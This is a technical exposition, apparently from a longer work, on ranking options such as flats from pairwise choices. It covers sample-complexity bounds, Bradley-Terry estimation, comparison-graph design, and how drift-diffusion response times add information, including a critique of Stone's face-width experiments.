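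Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, work out the cost of a full order when the analyst knows none of the margins. Let $\Delta_i$ be the margin between option $i$ and the option that is hardest to tell apart from it. To get the whole order right with probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm needs a number of answers of order

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \log\log\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\right).$$

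The double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly, is there because we don't know the margins. Under mild conditions, no algorithm that is reliable for every set of margins can do better by more than a constant factor. Ren and colleagues prove that separating two nearly tied flats by comparing both with a third reduces the number of choices by at most a constant factor, even if we know that the Bradley-Terry model holds. The same is true, in the worst case, of asking her to pick the best of several flats at once.

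The older analysis by Feige and colleagues used the smallest margin in the set for every option. Suppose that, among ten flats, each beats the next 75% of the time, except for one neighbouring pair at 55%. The two nearly tied flats contribute $1/0.05^2 = 400$ each to the sum, and the other eight contribute 16 each, which makes 928 before the logarithms. Using the smallest margin for all ten gives 4,000. Even when each flat has its own margin, the near-tie accounts for 86% of the total.

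She may not care which of the two comes first. If the better flat wins only 55% of the time, ranking them wrongly still gives her a flat she likes almost as much. We can therefore stop once we have an order in which no flat stands above one that would beat it more than, say, 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues cite algorithms that find such an order using on the order of $n\epsilon^{-2}\log(n/\delta)$ answers, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated margin, here 0.1. The algorithms require the margins to be consistent in the way that the Bradley-Terry model implies. This seems the better target for most practical purposes, since finding the exact order takes the most questions for flats she likes almost equally.

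### Choosing the next pair

Heckel and colleagues rank options by score, the probability of beating another option drawn at random. Their algorithm repeatedly compares each unplaced option with a random opponent and keeps an interval around its estimated score. When the interval shows that the option belongs, say, in the top five, the algorithm puts it there and stops asking about it. The remaining questions go to options near the cutoff.

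This saves most when we only want the best $k$ options. Let $g_i$ be the distance from option $i$'s score to the nearest score on the other side of the cutoff. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{g_i^2}.$$

If pairs are drawn at random in advance, every option must be compared as often as the ones at the cutoff, and the total number of comparisons is of order $n\log n/g^2$, where $g$ is the gap between the two scores on either side of the cutoff. Suppose we want the top 50 of 100 options with evenly spaced scores. An adaptive design needs only about a hundredth as many comparisons for an option ten places from the cutoff as for one right next to it. Leaving out the logarithms, its total is 3.25 divided by the squared spacing, while the random design needs 100 divided by the squared spacing, about 31 times as many. If all the top options were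 equally good and all the others equally bad, choosing pairs adaptively would save almost nothing.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a more precise result for models in which each option has a utility. As the permitted error probability goes to zero, the average number of answers their procedure uses matches the theoretical minimum, including the constant. The procedure divides the remaining questions among the pairs based on the answers so far. They report that nobody had previously established such a procedure, even for finding the single best option.

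Knowing that the Bradley-Terry model holds helps little with ranking. Heckel and colleagues prove that it can reduce the number of answers needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as all the choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Relying on the model can also lead to errors when it doesn't hold. They simulated ten options that followed the model, then replaced a growing fraction of the choice probabilities with random numbers. Their own algorithm kept finding the best option, while two algorithms that assume more structure failed more and more often.

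The result changes when people almost never contradict themselves. If they make no errors, a sorting algorithm needs on the order of $n\log n$ answers to find the best option, while comparing randomly paired options takes on the order of $n^2\log n$. Random pairing needs more answers because the two options are usually far apart in the order, so the answer is predictable and we learn little from it.

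Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021) quantify this in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. In the Bradley-Terry model, one answer adds precision $P(1-P)$ to an estimated utility difference, where $P$ is the probability of either choice. This is 0.25 for a tie, 0.045 for a difference of 3 and 0.0066 for a difference of 5. So without response times, it takes about 38 answers about a pair 5 units apart to add as much precision as one answer about a tie. Near-ties still take the most answers to put in order, because we have to estimate a very small difference precisely enough to tell its sign.

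Chen and colleagues study how well we can recover the full order from randomly drawn pairs. Let neighbouring options differ in utility by $\beta$, and let $a$ be the average number of answers per pair. If the range of utilities is wide, each option has only about $1/\beta$ others close enough to be informative. Each informative answer adds evidence proportional to $\beta^2$ about which of two neighbours is better, so the total evidence is proportional to $a \times \frac1\beta \times \beta^2 = a\beta$. When $a\beta$ is below 1, the number of misordered pairs per option is at best of order $\sqrt{1/(a\beta)}$, up to a maximum of order $n$, the number of options. When $a\beta$ is above 1, the number of misordered pairs falls exponentially as $a\beta$ grows. Their algorithm first sorts the options into groups of similar utility, then estimates utilities within each group using only the answers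 about pairs that are close in utility.

Combining this with the bound from Ren and colleagues shows when adaptive questions reduce the number of answers needed for a full order. An exact order needs $a\beta$ to be of order $\log n$, which over about $n^2/2$ pairs requires on the order of $n^2\log n/\beta$ answers. Adaptive questions need on the order of $n\log n/\beta^2$. The ratio is $n\beta$, the distance in utility between the best and the worst option. If 100 flats span ten units, choosing the pairs adaptively reduces the number of answers by a factor of ten, up to a constant. If they span only one unit, comparing any two flats is informative, and random pairs do almost as well.

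### Estimating utilities and designing the comparisons

So far we have counted questions for an order. The same choices also yield utilities if we trust the Bradley-Terry model, and the number of answers then depends on how precise we want to be. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, find the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee. For $n$ options and $m$ answers on a well-chosen set of pairs, the expected squared error, summed over all the utilities, is of order

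$$\frac{n^2}{m}.$$

The error per option is therefore of order $n/m$, and keeping it fixed requires a number of answers proportional to $n$, without the logarithmic factor that sorting needs. The maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of utilities that makes the observed answers most probable, achieves this rate. The result requires a limit on how far apart the utilities can be. If she would choose A over C a thousand times out of a thousand, we can't tell from her choices whether their utilities differ by 10 or 20.

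How accurately we can estimate utilities depends heavily on which pairs we compare. The comparison graph has a dot for each option and a line between any two that we compare. It must be connected, since otherwise we can't compare the utilities in one part with those in another. Shah and colleagues show that, among connected graphs, comparing all pairs achieves the best rate, and so does a star, in which we compare one option with each of the others. The error is of order at least $n^3/m$ for a chain, in which we compare each option only with the next, and for two groups with many comparisons within each but only one pair linking them.

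An analogy with electrical circuits explains why. Treat every answer as a wire with a resistance of one ohm between the two options. Ten answers about the same pair are ten wires in parallel, with a joint resistance of a tenth of an ohm, and resistances along a chain add up. When all the utilities are close together, the variance of an estimated utility difference is approximately four times the resistance between the two options. With 90 answers about ten flats, we get:

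| Comparisons | Answers per pair | Largest resistance between two flats | Standard error of that utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flat with the next in a chain | 10 on each of 9 pairs | 0.9 | 1.90 |
| One flat with each of the others | 10 on each of 9 pairs | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Every flat with every other | 2 on each of 45 pairs | 0.1 | 0.63 |

Comparing the two ends of the chain requires adding up nine uncertain differences. Matching the precision of the last row would take nine times as many answers. The star does much better with the same number of pairs, but only if the flat in the centre is middling. If it is far better than the others, she will choose it every time and we will learn little about the rest.

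Asking about all 4,950 pairs of 100 flats is impractical. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing each option with a small, fixed number of others, arranged so that no large group has only a few links to the rest. Such graphs are called expanders, and choosing the partners at random usually produces one. With six partners per flat there are only 300 pairs, and the error still shrinks at the best rate. In an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, they assigned 140 workers per task to five different comparison graphs and had them judge areas, ages and distances. The estimates were generally best when the graph contained all pairs and worst when it was a chain.

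According to *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization* (2025), most theoretical results on the Bradley-Terry model assume that every pair is equally likely to be in the comparison graph. Real data rarely fit this assumption, because people see popular options far more often than obscure ones. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) drops it. For each pair, the paper bounds the error in the estimated utility difference by the sum of two terms, one of order $\sqrt{R\log n}$, where $R$ is the resistance between the two options, and one of order $(\log n)^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how well connected the whole graph is. The bound holds for all pairs at once with high probability, provided that the graph is sufficiently well connected and the range of utilities is limited. An analyst can therefore tell which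 utility differences can be estimated well from an uneven set of comparisons. For example, two popular flats may have a low resistance between them even though both are poorly linked to an obscure one.

### Comparisons or ratings

We could also skip the comparisons and ask her to rate each flat from 0 to 100. A rating seems to carry more information than a choice, since we can turn two ratings into a choice but not the reverse. Shah and colleagues point out that this argument assumes people make the same errors in both formats. They tested the assumption on seven tasks, with 100 workers per task, half of them giving numbers and half choosing between pairs. They then turned the numbers into choices and compared the error rates:

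| Task | Error, choices | Error, ratings turned into choices | Median time, choices | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising slogans | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
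| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Choosing was faster than rating in every task and more accurate in six of the seven. The advantage is less clear for preferences. The slogans and search results have no correct answers, so for these "error" means disagreement between workers, which includes differences in taste. Workers disagreed slightly less about slogans when they rated them than when they chose between them.

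Whether ratings or choices work better depends on how noisy each answer is, once we allow for the detail that a choice leaves out, and not on the number of options. Shah and colleagues prove that, if we spread the questions evenly, the error shrinks at the same rate for both formats as we collect more answers, and grows at the same rate as we add options. When they estimated the underlying quantities from five workers at a time, choices gave about half the squared error of ratings for distances (0.17 against 0.33), a somewhat smaller error for piano notes, and practically the same error for spelling. These are errors per answer sheet, so the time that choices save is an additional advantage.

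### Using what we know about the options

The counting argument started from all $n!$ orders, but many of them may be implausible. Suppose that she cares only about size and always prefers the flat closer to her ideal size. If we ask her to choose between 40 and 60 square metres, her answer shows whether her ideal is below or above the midpoint, 50. Ten flats have 45 such midpoints, which divide the possible ideals into 46 intervals, and each interval corresponds to one order. By halving the number of remaining intervals each time, we can find the right one with six questions instead of 22.

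Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, extend this to $d$ features. Each option is a point in $d$-dimensional space, the person has an ideal point, and she prefers whatever lies closer to it. This includes the case in which utility is a weighted sum of the features, since an ideal point very far away has the same effect. If $Q(n,d)$ is the number of possible orders, then

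$$Q(n,d) = Q(n-1,d) + (n-1)\,Q(n-1,d-1),$$

starting from $Q(1,d) = Q(n,0) = 1$. With two features, ten flats have 916 possible orders instead of 3.6 million, so the minimum falls to 10 answers. For 100 flats there are about 12 million possible orders and the minimum is 24 answers, compared with 525 when any order is possible. In general, the number of orders grows like $n^{2d}$ and the minimum like $2d\log_2 n$.

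Their algorithm adds the flats one at a time in random order and skips any comparison that earlier answers already determine. Each answer confines her ideal point to one side of a line, or of a plane if there are three features. After a few dozen answers, the remaining region is so small that very few new lines cross it, so few of the later comparisons require a question. If all possible orders are equally likely, the average number of questions is at most a constant times $d\log_2 n$. In simulations with 100 options and between 1 and 100 features, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

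None of this helps if we draw the pairs at random. The order is certain only once we have asked about every line that borders the final region, and there are at least $d$ of these. With two features and 100 flats, we would need at least 3,500 random pairs for an even chance of including all the bordering lines.

Jamieson and Nowak also adapt the method to people who give the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated. Instead of asking them about A and B again, the algorithm has them compare each with other options that might lie between the two, and takes a vote among the answers. They tested it on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, after placing the sounds in a space of two or three dimensions. The algorithm used 14.5% of the possible comparisons in two dimensions and 18.5% in three. Its results disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs in two dimensions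 and 29% in three, but even the placement built from the full set of judgements disagreed with them on 23% and 21%. More questions wouldn't remove that part of the error, because it comes from describing the sounds with too few dimensions or from inconsistencies in the judgements themselves. The same kind of error will arise if a flat-hunter cares about street noise and we have recorded only size and rent.

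We don't always have to know the features in advance. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) ranks language models on many tasks together and assumes that a few hidden factors explain the utilities on all of them. Answers about one task then help estimate the utilities on the others, and the number of comparisons needed per task grows linearly rather than quadratically with the size of the problem, ignoring logarithmic factors.

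### Matching the questions to the aim

In the table below, "adaptive" means that we choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers. The number of options is $n$, and $\Delta_i$ is the margin between option $i$ and its closest rival. Fully ordering ten flats takes 22 to 25 adaptive questions if there are no mistakes, well below the 61 we needed for a scale based on gambles.

| Aim | Assumptions | Number of answers | With 100 options |
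|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | No mistakes, adaptive | At least $\log_2(n!)$ | 525; merge sort takes at most 573 |
| Full order | No mistakes, random pairs | Nearly all $n(n-1)/2$ | 4,916 for an even chance |
| Full order | 10% of answers wrong, independent errors, adaptive | $2.28\,n\log_2 n$ | About 1,500 |
| Full order | 30% of answers wrong, independent errors, adaptive | $10.5\,n\log_2 n$ | About 7,000 |
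| Full order | More errors on closer pairs, adaptive | Order of $\sum 1/\Delta_i^2$, times a logarithm | Depends on the near-ties; a majority vote on one pair at 55% takes about 270 |
| Best 50 options | Evenly spaced scores, adaptive | Sum of inverse squared distances from the cutoff, times a logarithm | Roughly a thirtieth of what random pairs need |
| Utility differences with a standard error of 0.5 | Bradley-Terry model, similar utilities, well-connected graph | About $16(n-1)$ | About 1,600 |
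| Full order | No mistakes, an ideal point in two known features, adaptive | About $4\log_2 n$ | At least 24 |

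## How much information a response time adds

Without response times, we need about 38 answers comparing two flats 5 units apart to gain as much precision as one answer about a tie gives. With response times, two or three answers are enough, provided that the drift-diffusion model (DDM) holds and we know the barrier. But response times add almost nothing when she likes two flats nearly equally. Both results follow from a short calculation.

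### The information in one answer

We keep the model as before, with drift $v$, unit noise and barriers at $+b$ and $-b$. Let $z$ be her choice, +1 for A and −1 for B, and let $t$ be her decision time. The probability of choosing A and the average decision time are

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad E[t] = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v},$$

and the average time is $b^2$ when $v=0$. The hyperbolic tangent $\tanh(bv)$ is just $2P-1$, so this is the formula we used earlier for the average decision time.

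Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down a parameter, which here is $v$. If one answer carries information $I$, then no unbiased estimate from $n$ independent answers can have a variance below $1/(nI)$. To calculate $I$ we need the probability of each combination of choice and time, which Echenique and colleagues give as

$$f(z,t) = \tfrac12\, \exp\!\left(bzv - \tfrac{v^2 t}{2}\right)\varphi(t).$$

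Here $\varphi(t)$ is the density of decision times at zero drift, so it does not depend on $v$. The logarithm of $f$ is $bzv - v^2t/2$ plus terms without $v$. Its first derivative with respect to $v$ is $bz - vt$ and its second is $-t$. Fisher information is the average of the second derivative with its sign reversed, so

$$I_{\text{choice and time}} = E[t] = \frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}.$$

A choice and its time together carry as much information about the drift as the average decision takes, in the model's units.

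For the choice alone, the information is $(dP/dv)^2/[P(1-P)]$. Since $dP/dv = 2bP(1-P)$, this comes to

$$I_{\text{choice}} = 4b^2P(1-P) = b^2\,\text{sech}^2(bv),$$

where $\text{sech}^2(bv)$ is $1-\tanh^2(bv)$. With $b=1/2$ it is the precision $P(1-P)$ that we used for the Bradley-Terry model.

The density $f$ is a product of one factor containing only $z$ and another containing only $t$. For a given drift, then, the choice and the time are independent, and the information in the time is the difference between the two formulas. With $b=1$ we get:

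| Drift | She picks the better option | Choice alone | Choice and time | Answers for a standard error of 0.2, choices alone | The same, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 0.990 | 0.997 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 32 | 27 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 0.76 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.071 | 0.48 | 354 | 52 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 0.33 | about 2,500 | 75 |

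A drift of 1 here corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of 2, because the logistic curve multiplies the drift by $2b$. The last two columns assume enough answers for the Fisher bound to be a good guide. But after 75 answers at a drift of 3, there is an 83% chance that she has never picked the worse flat, in which case her choices alone put no upper limit on the drift.

Under this model, watching the evidence build up, say through a brain scanner, would add nothing to what we can learn about the drift from the choice and response time. When we observe a process with constant drift and unit noise for a time $t$, all the information about the drift is in where the process ends and how long it took. We know from the choice whether the evidence ended at $+b$ or $-b$, and the response time gives $t$.

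### Near-ties and easy questions

We saw earlier that changes in drift barely affect the average decision time near a tie or the choices on easy questions. With $b=1$, the average time falls from 1 at a drift of zero to 0.997 at a drift of 0.1, while individual times have a standard deviation of about 0.82. An analyst would need about 60,000 answers for that difference to equal one standard error. Over the same range, the share of choices going to the better flat rises from 50% to 55%, a difference that equals one standard error with 100 answers.

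When the drift rises from 2 to 3, the expected number of reversals in 100 answers falls from 1.8 to 0.2, which is hard to detect. The average response time falls from 0.48 to 0.33, a drop of more than four times the standard error of the average after 100 answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, compare this to a teacher trying to find the best student with questions that everyone gets right. She can either set harder questions or time the answers to the easy ones.

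Li and colleagues also warn that decision times do not always improve an estimate when most questions are hard. This is a limitation of their estimator, whose guarantee uses the shortest average decision time in the set for every question. Adding times can't make the data less informative, because the information with times, $b\tanh(bv)/v$, is never smaller than the information without them, $b^2\,\text{sech}^2(bv)$.

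A more cautious person, with a higher barrier, gives more information per answer if we record her response times. Li and colleagues say that her choices also become more informative, which is true only up to a point. At a drift of 1, raising the barrier from 1 to 2 increases the joint information in choice and response time from 0.76 to 1.93. But the information in the choice alone falls from 0.42 to 0.28, because she now picks the better flat 98% of the time.

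These figures assume that decision times are known exactly. Suppose a tie takes her one second on average and her non-decision time varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. For an analyst who works from average times, the contribution of the time then falls from 0.41 to 0.22 at a drift of 2, and from 0.32 to 0.09 at a drift of 3. The loss is greatest on the easiest questions, where decisions are short and the extra variation is large by comparison. A gain of more than thirtyfold at a drift of 3 therefore requires response times with less of this variation than most questionnaires provide.

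### What times can do for an ordering

A response time alone doesn't show which option she prefers. In the density above, the factor containing $t$ depends on $v$ only through $v^2$, so a drift of 2 towards A and a drift of 2 towards B produce the same distribution of times. *Increasing Gambler's Ruin duration and Brownian Motion exit times* (2023) proves a stronger version of the link between ease and speed, which is that at every moment she is at least as likely to be still undecided if the drift is closer to zero. This follows from the density, because the ratio of the density for a larger drift to that for a smaller one falls steadily as $t$ increases, which is enough to order the two distributions. The paper's proof uses random walks instead because the result did not seem easy to obtain from the density.

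The symmetry depends on her starting midway between the barriers. If she leans towards A before looking at the flats, a drift towards A produces quicker answers than an equal drift towards B, so her response times provide some information about the direction of the drift.

When she starts midway, times do not help us decide which of two directly compared flats is better, if we know the size of the difference. After any series of answers, the odds that the drift is $v$ rather than $-v$ have changed by a factor of

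$$\exp\!\Big(2bv\sum_i z_i\Big),$$

and the times have cancelled out. All that counts is the lead of one flat over the other. Times could tell an analyst who doesn't know the size of the difference how large a lead to require. But we saw that this matters most for distinguishing pairs at 55% from pairs at 75%, and the average times of those pairs differ by only about 9%, far less than the variation from one answer to the next.

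Response times do help us estimate the gap between two flats she has never compared directly. Suppose A lies 3 above C and B lies 2 above C, and we have asked only "A or C?" and "B or C?" She nearly always rejects C. Without times, we would need about 460 answers to each question for the estimated gap between A and B to reach two standard errors. With times, we would need about 20. The star design is weak when the flat in the centre is very good or very bad, and response times largely remove that weakness.

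When we can ask her "A or B?", it is better to do so, because about ten answers give the same precision without any timing. Response times help most when we can't ask that question directly, as with the online retailer that Li and colleagues describe. Each customer chooses between a product and skipping it, so every product is compared with the same option, and customers nearly always skip. *ResponseRank* also cites research in which using response times to model utility differences improved predictions of new choices.

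Near-ties still require many answers even when we link pairs. With or without its response time, one answer carries at most $b^2$ of information, the amount provided by a choice between equally good flats. We therefore still need a number of answers proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to separate two flats that differ by a small amount $\epsilon$, whichever flats we compare them with. In the earlier example of ten flats, one near-tie accounted for 86% of the total, and recording response times would not have reduced its share.

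### A better constant at the same rate

At a drift of 2, we need 6.8 times as many answers with choices alone as with choices and response times. This ratio is the same for a standard error of 0.2 or 0.1, because the squared error falls as $1/n$ with or without response times, which only reduce the constant that multiplies $1/n$. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 1,400 answers without times and about 210 with them, four times as many as a standard error of 0.2 requires in each case.

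Each timed answer adds a fixed amount of information, just as each untimed answer does, so response times reduce the squared error by a constant factor but don't change how fast it falls with the number of answers, $n$. If they made it fall as $1/n^2$, the advantage would keep growing with $n$, and the error would eventually be smaller than that of any method with the slower rate, however good that method's constant.

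The constant can still make a large difference. For choices alone it is $\cosh^2(bv)/b^2$, which grows like $e^{2bv}$ when the drift is large. With $b=1$, each additional unit of drift then multiplies the number of answers needed by about seven. When response times are added, the constant at large drifts is roughly $v/b$, so it grows only in proportion to the drift. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a similar contrast for learned reward models.

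All of this assumes that we know the barrier. If we don't, we need response times to separate it from the drift. Take one person with a barrier of 1 and a drift of 1, and another with a barrier of 2 and a drift of 0.5. Both choose the better flat 88% of the time, because choices depend only on the product $bv$, so no number of untimed answers would distinguish them. But their average decision times are 0.76 and 3.05. Dividing the average choice, 0.76, by the average time gives $v/b$, which is 1 for the first person and 0.25 for the second. As Echenique and colleagues point out, we can combine this with the estimate of $bv$ from choices, which is 1 for both people, to solve for the barrier and the drift.

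The Fisher calculation above overstates the precision of $v$ when we also have to estimate the barrier. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, cite the $1/n$ rate as a result for known barriers. For an unknown barrier that many people share, they prove that their estimate of the average drift converges to the true value. We don't need to know a person's barrier to tell whether their gap from A to C is twice their gap from B to C, because the barrier cancels in the ratio if it stays the same across the questions.

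### Information per second

A hard question gives more information than an easy one even when we record response times, but it also takes longer. The information in the choice and response time together equals the average decision time, so information per unit of decision time is 1 for every drift and barrier. A cautious person's answers therefore give more information each, but no more per minute of deliberation than anyone else's.

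People also spend time reading and pressing keys, and that time yields no information about the drift. Suppose again that ties take one second on average, and that non-decision time is a constant half-second:

| Drift | Average decision time | Joint information per second of deciding | Joint information per second in total | Information from choices alone per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
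| 0 | 1.00 s | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.76 s | 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.48 s | 1 | 0.49 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.33 s | 1 | 0.40 | 0.012 |

Non-decision time gives hard questions an advantage because the fixed half-second is a smaller share of a longer response. Even so, when response times are recorded, a question at a drift of 3 yields 60% as much information per second as a tie, compared with less than 2% when only choices are recorded.

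Li and colleagues argue instead that easy questions give more information for the time spent once we use decision times. The two claims are compatible because the table concerns information about the drift for one pair, while Li and colleagues want to estimate the weights that a person puts on the features of the options. A question with a large difference in features is both easier and more revealing about those weights.

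Suppose our flat-hunter cares only about size, and each extra 10 square metres is worth $w$ to her, where the true value of $w$ is 1. If two flats differ by $d$ such steps, the drift is $wd$, and the information about $w$ is $d^2$ times the information about the drift. With $b=1$, a choice and its response time together give information about $w$ of 0.76 for a difference of one step, 1.93 for two and 2.99 for three. The choice alone gives 0.42, 0.28 and 0.09. If we record only choices, we should therefore offer her flats that differ by about 12 square metres, so that she picks the larger one about 92% of the time. If we also record response times, the more the flats differ in size, the better, and the advantage per second is even greater because she decides faster.

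Simulations by Li and colleagues are consistent with this. They made the questions easier by multiplying all the features of the simulated options by a common factor. As the factor grew, estimates that used decision times identified the best option more often, while estimates from choices alone eventually did worse. With real flats, however, the twentieth additional square metre may be worth less to her than the first. If so, a question about very different flats measures a weight that doesn't apply to similar ones.

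### Stone's experiments with faces

James Stone, a psychologist at Sheffield University, tried to measure the information in choices and response times directly. He used judgements about pictures, for which the experimenter knows the strength of the stimulus. In Stone (2014), *Using reaction times and binary responses to estimate psychophysical performance*, one observer saw an upright and an upside-down picture of the same face and pressed a key to show which looked wider. The width of one picture varied in 21 steps, from 10% narrower to 10% wider than the other. Each step appeared 20 times, for 420 trials in total.

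Choices and response times gave similar estimates of the size of the illusion. Based on the choices, the upside-down face had to be 3.1% wider to look the same width as the upright one, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Based on the times alone, it had to be 3.4% wider, with a standard error of 0.4. A single response time doesn't show which face looked wider, but Stone could still locate this point from the times because he knew the widths and could look for the one at which the observer was slowest. The estimates of how sharply responses changed with width differed more, with the one from times 27% higher than the one from choices.

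Stone then calculated mutual information, the average amount, in bits, by which seeing a response reduces our uncertainty about which width the observer saw. He first calculated it for averages over the 20 trials at each width. For a single trial, he divided the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 and applied a formula for measurements with Gaussian noise. He reported 0.87 bits from a response time and 2.68 bits from a choice. For both together, he gave a range from 2.68 bits, if the time adds nothing to the choice, to 3.55 bits, if they share no information.

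A choice between two answers can carry at most one bit, so 2.68 bits is impossible. The formula treats each keypress as if it were a reading on a continuous scale. Stone's intermediate result of 4.82 bits, obtained from the proportion of choices at each width, is also impossible, because there are only $\log_2 21 = 4.39$ bits of uncertainty about which of 21 equally common widths was on the screen.

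A later preprint, Stone (2021), *Using Information Theory to Measure Psychophysical Performance*, reports the same task with five observers and a revised method. Stone plotted each observer's average time against the proportion of choices at the 21 widths. He measured the spread of these points, then the spread that remained around a fitted diffusion model, this time allowing errors in the times and the choices to be correlated. He used the ratio of the two spreads to calculate the mutual information for averages, which he converted to single trials as before. The results were 0.075 bits from times, 0.970 from choices and 1.62 from both. Since 1.62 is well above 1.045, the sum of the first two, he suggested that choices and times act synergistically.

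The conversion can produce this surplus by itself. Converting 0.970 and 0.075 back to averages over 20 trials gives 2.93 and 0.84 bits. If these simply add up, with no synergy, the total is about 3.76 bits. Stone's formula converts that to 1.67 bits for a single trial, slightly more than he found. His own model also rules out synergy. In a DDM with fixed barriers, choice and time are independent once we know the width, so together they can't carry more information than the sum of their separate contributions.

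With Stone's average fitted values, the diffusion model gives more believable figures of about 0.58 bits from a choice, 0.13 from a decision time and 0.71 from both. These figures are approximate because the averages hide differences between the five observers. They still support his more modest conclusion that an experimenter who discards the times loses information.

Stone also predicted in 2014 that times would carry more information when observers hurry, and that choices would carry more when they aim for accuracy. The Fisher calculation suggests the opposite. Hurrying lowers the barrier, and at a drift of 2, lowering the barrier from 1 to 1/2 reduces the time's share of the joint information from 85% to 45%. Hurried choices are less predictable, so they carry more information about strength relative to the times.

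### Two meanings of information

With the same 21 widths and the same fitted values, adding response times raises the mutual information by only about 22% but the average Fisher information by 86%. Mutual information measures how well a response identifies the stimulus among those the experimenter might have shown, so it depends on the range of stimuli and how often each appears. Fisher information measures how precisely we can estimate a strength from many answers at that strength, and it doesn't depend on the other stimuli in the experiment.

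The difference is clearest in an experiment with only two equally common stimuli, one with a drift of 3 and the other with a drift of −3. A choice almost always identifies the stimulus, so it carries 0.975 bits. The time carries none, because its distribution is the same for both stimuli. Yet the time provides 97% of the Fisher information about the strength. The first comparison matters for learning which flat someone prefers, and the second for learning how much they prefer it.

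Perceptual experiments can therefore show how choices and response times vary with a stimulus strength that the experimenter controls, but not that a utility difference drives decisions in the same way as a difference in width. Echenique and colleagues note that psychologists developed the DDM for stimuli whose strength they could measure objectively, whereas an economist must estimate utilities along with the rest of the model. Whether people follow the model well enough when choosing between things they like has to be tested separately.

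Stone's method of finding the point of equality carries over to preferences if we can vary one attribute. We could vary the rent of flat A and record how long the flat-hunter takes to choose between A and B. She would be slowest at the rent that makes the two flats equally attractive, and the difference between that rent and the actual rent measures her preference in money. Response times at that rent would add little information, so we would have to locate it from her quicker choices at higher and lower rents.

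## Estimating utilities from choices and times together

Once we have a flat-hunter's choices and response times, we can estimate the utility difference between two flats with a tally and a division. We subtract her non-decision time from each response time, which leaves the decision times $t_i$. We code each choice $z_i$ as +1 if she took the first flat and −1 if she took the second. Then we divide the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times and multiply by the barrier:

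$$\hat v = b\,\frac{\sum_i z_i}{\sum_i t_i}.$$

### One pair at a time

For a single pair, this ratio is the maximum likelihood estimate, the drift that makes her answers most probable. We saw that the logarithm of the density of one answer is $bzv - v^2t/2$ plus terms without $v$. For a series of answers, we therefore maximise

$$bv\sum_i z_i - \frac{v^2}{2}\sum_i t_i.$$

The derivative with respect to $v$ is $b\sum z_i - v\sum t_i$, and setting it to zero gives the ratio. The second derivative is $-\sum t_i$, so the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{\sum t_i}$.

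Take a new flat-hunter with a barrier of 1, which means that a tie takes her one second on average. She chooses A over C in 20 of 20 trials and B over C in 20 of 20 trials, but she is faster with B:

| | A or C | B or C | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the first flat | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | |
| Total decision time | 10.0 s | 6.7 s | |
| Estimated difference | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard error | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

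Her choices alone can't separate A from B. The Bradley-Terry likelihood keeps rising as we make either difference larger, so both estimates are infinite. Li and colleagues use a common fix from Wagenmakers and colleagues (2007), which treats 20 out of 20 as 19.5 out of 20. This makes both differences 1.83 and leaves A and B tied.

If the true differences are 2 and 3, counting wins and tossing a coin when the counts are equal would pick the wrong flat, A, in about 37% of repetitions of this experiment. Comparing the ratios would pick A in about 2%.

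We have to add up the times before dividing. If we calculated $z/t$ for each answer and averaged the results, the few very short times would dominate the average, and we would estimate a true drift of 2 as about 2.9. The ratio of sums is also slightly too high on average, but only by about 2% with 20 answers.

### Correcting for non-decision time

Suppose we forget to subtract 0.1 seconds of non-decision time from each trial. The totals become 12.0 and 8.7 seconds, and the estimates fall to 1.67 and 2.30. B's lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.63, because the same tenth of a second is a larger share of a quick answer than of a slow one. Subtracting too much has the opposite effect:

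| Error in the correction, per trial | A over C | B over C | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 s too little subtracted | 1.67 | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.367 s too little subtracted | 1.15 | 1.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 s too much subtracted | 2.50 | 4.26 | 1.76 |

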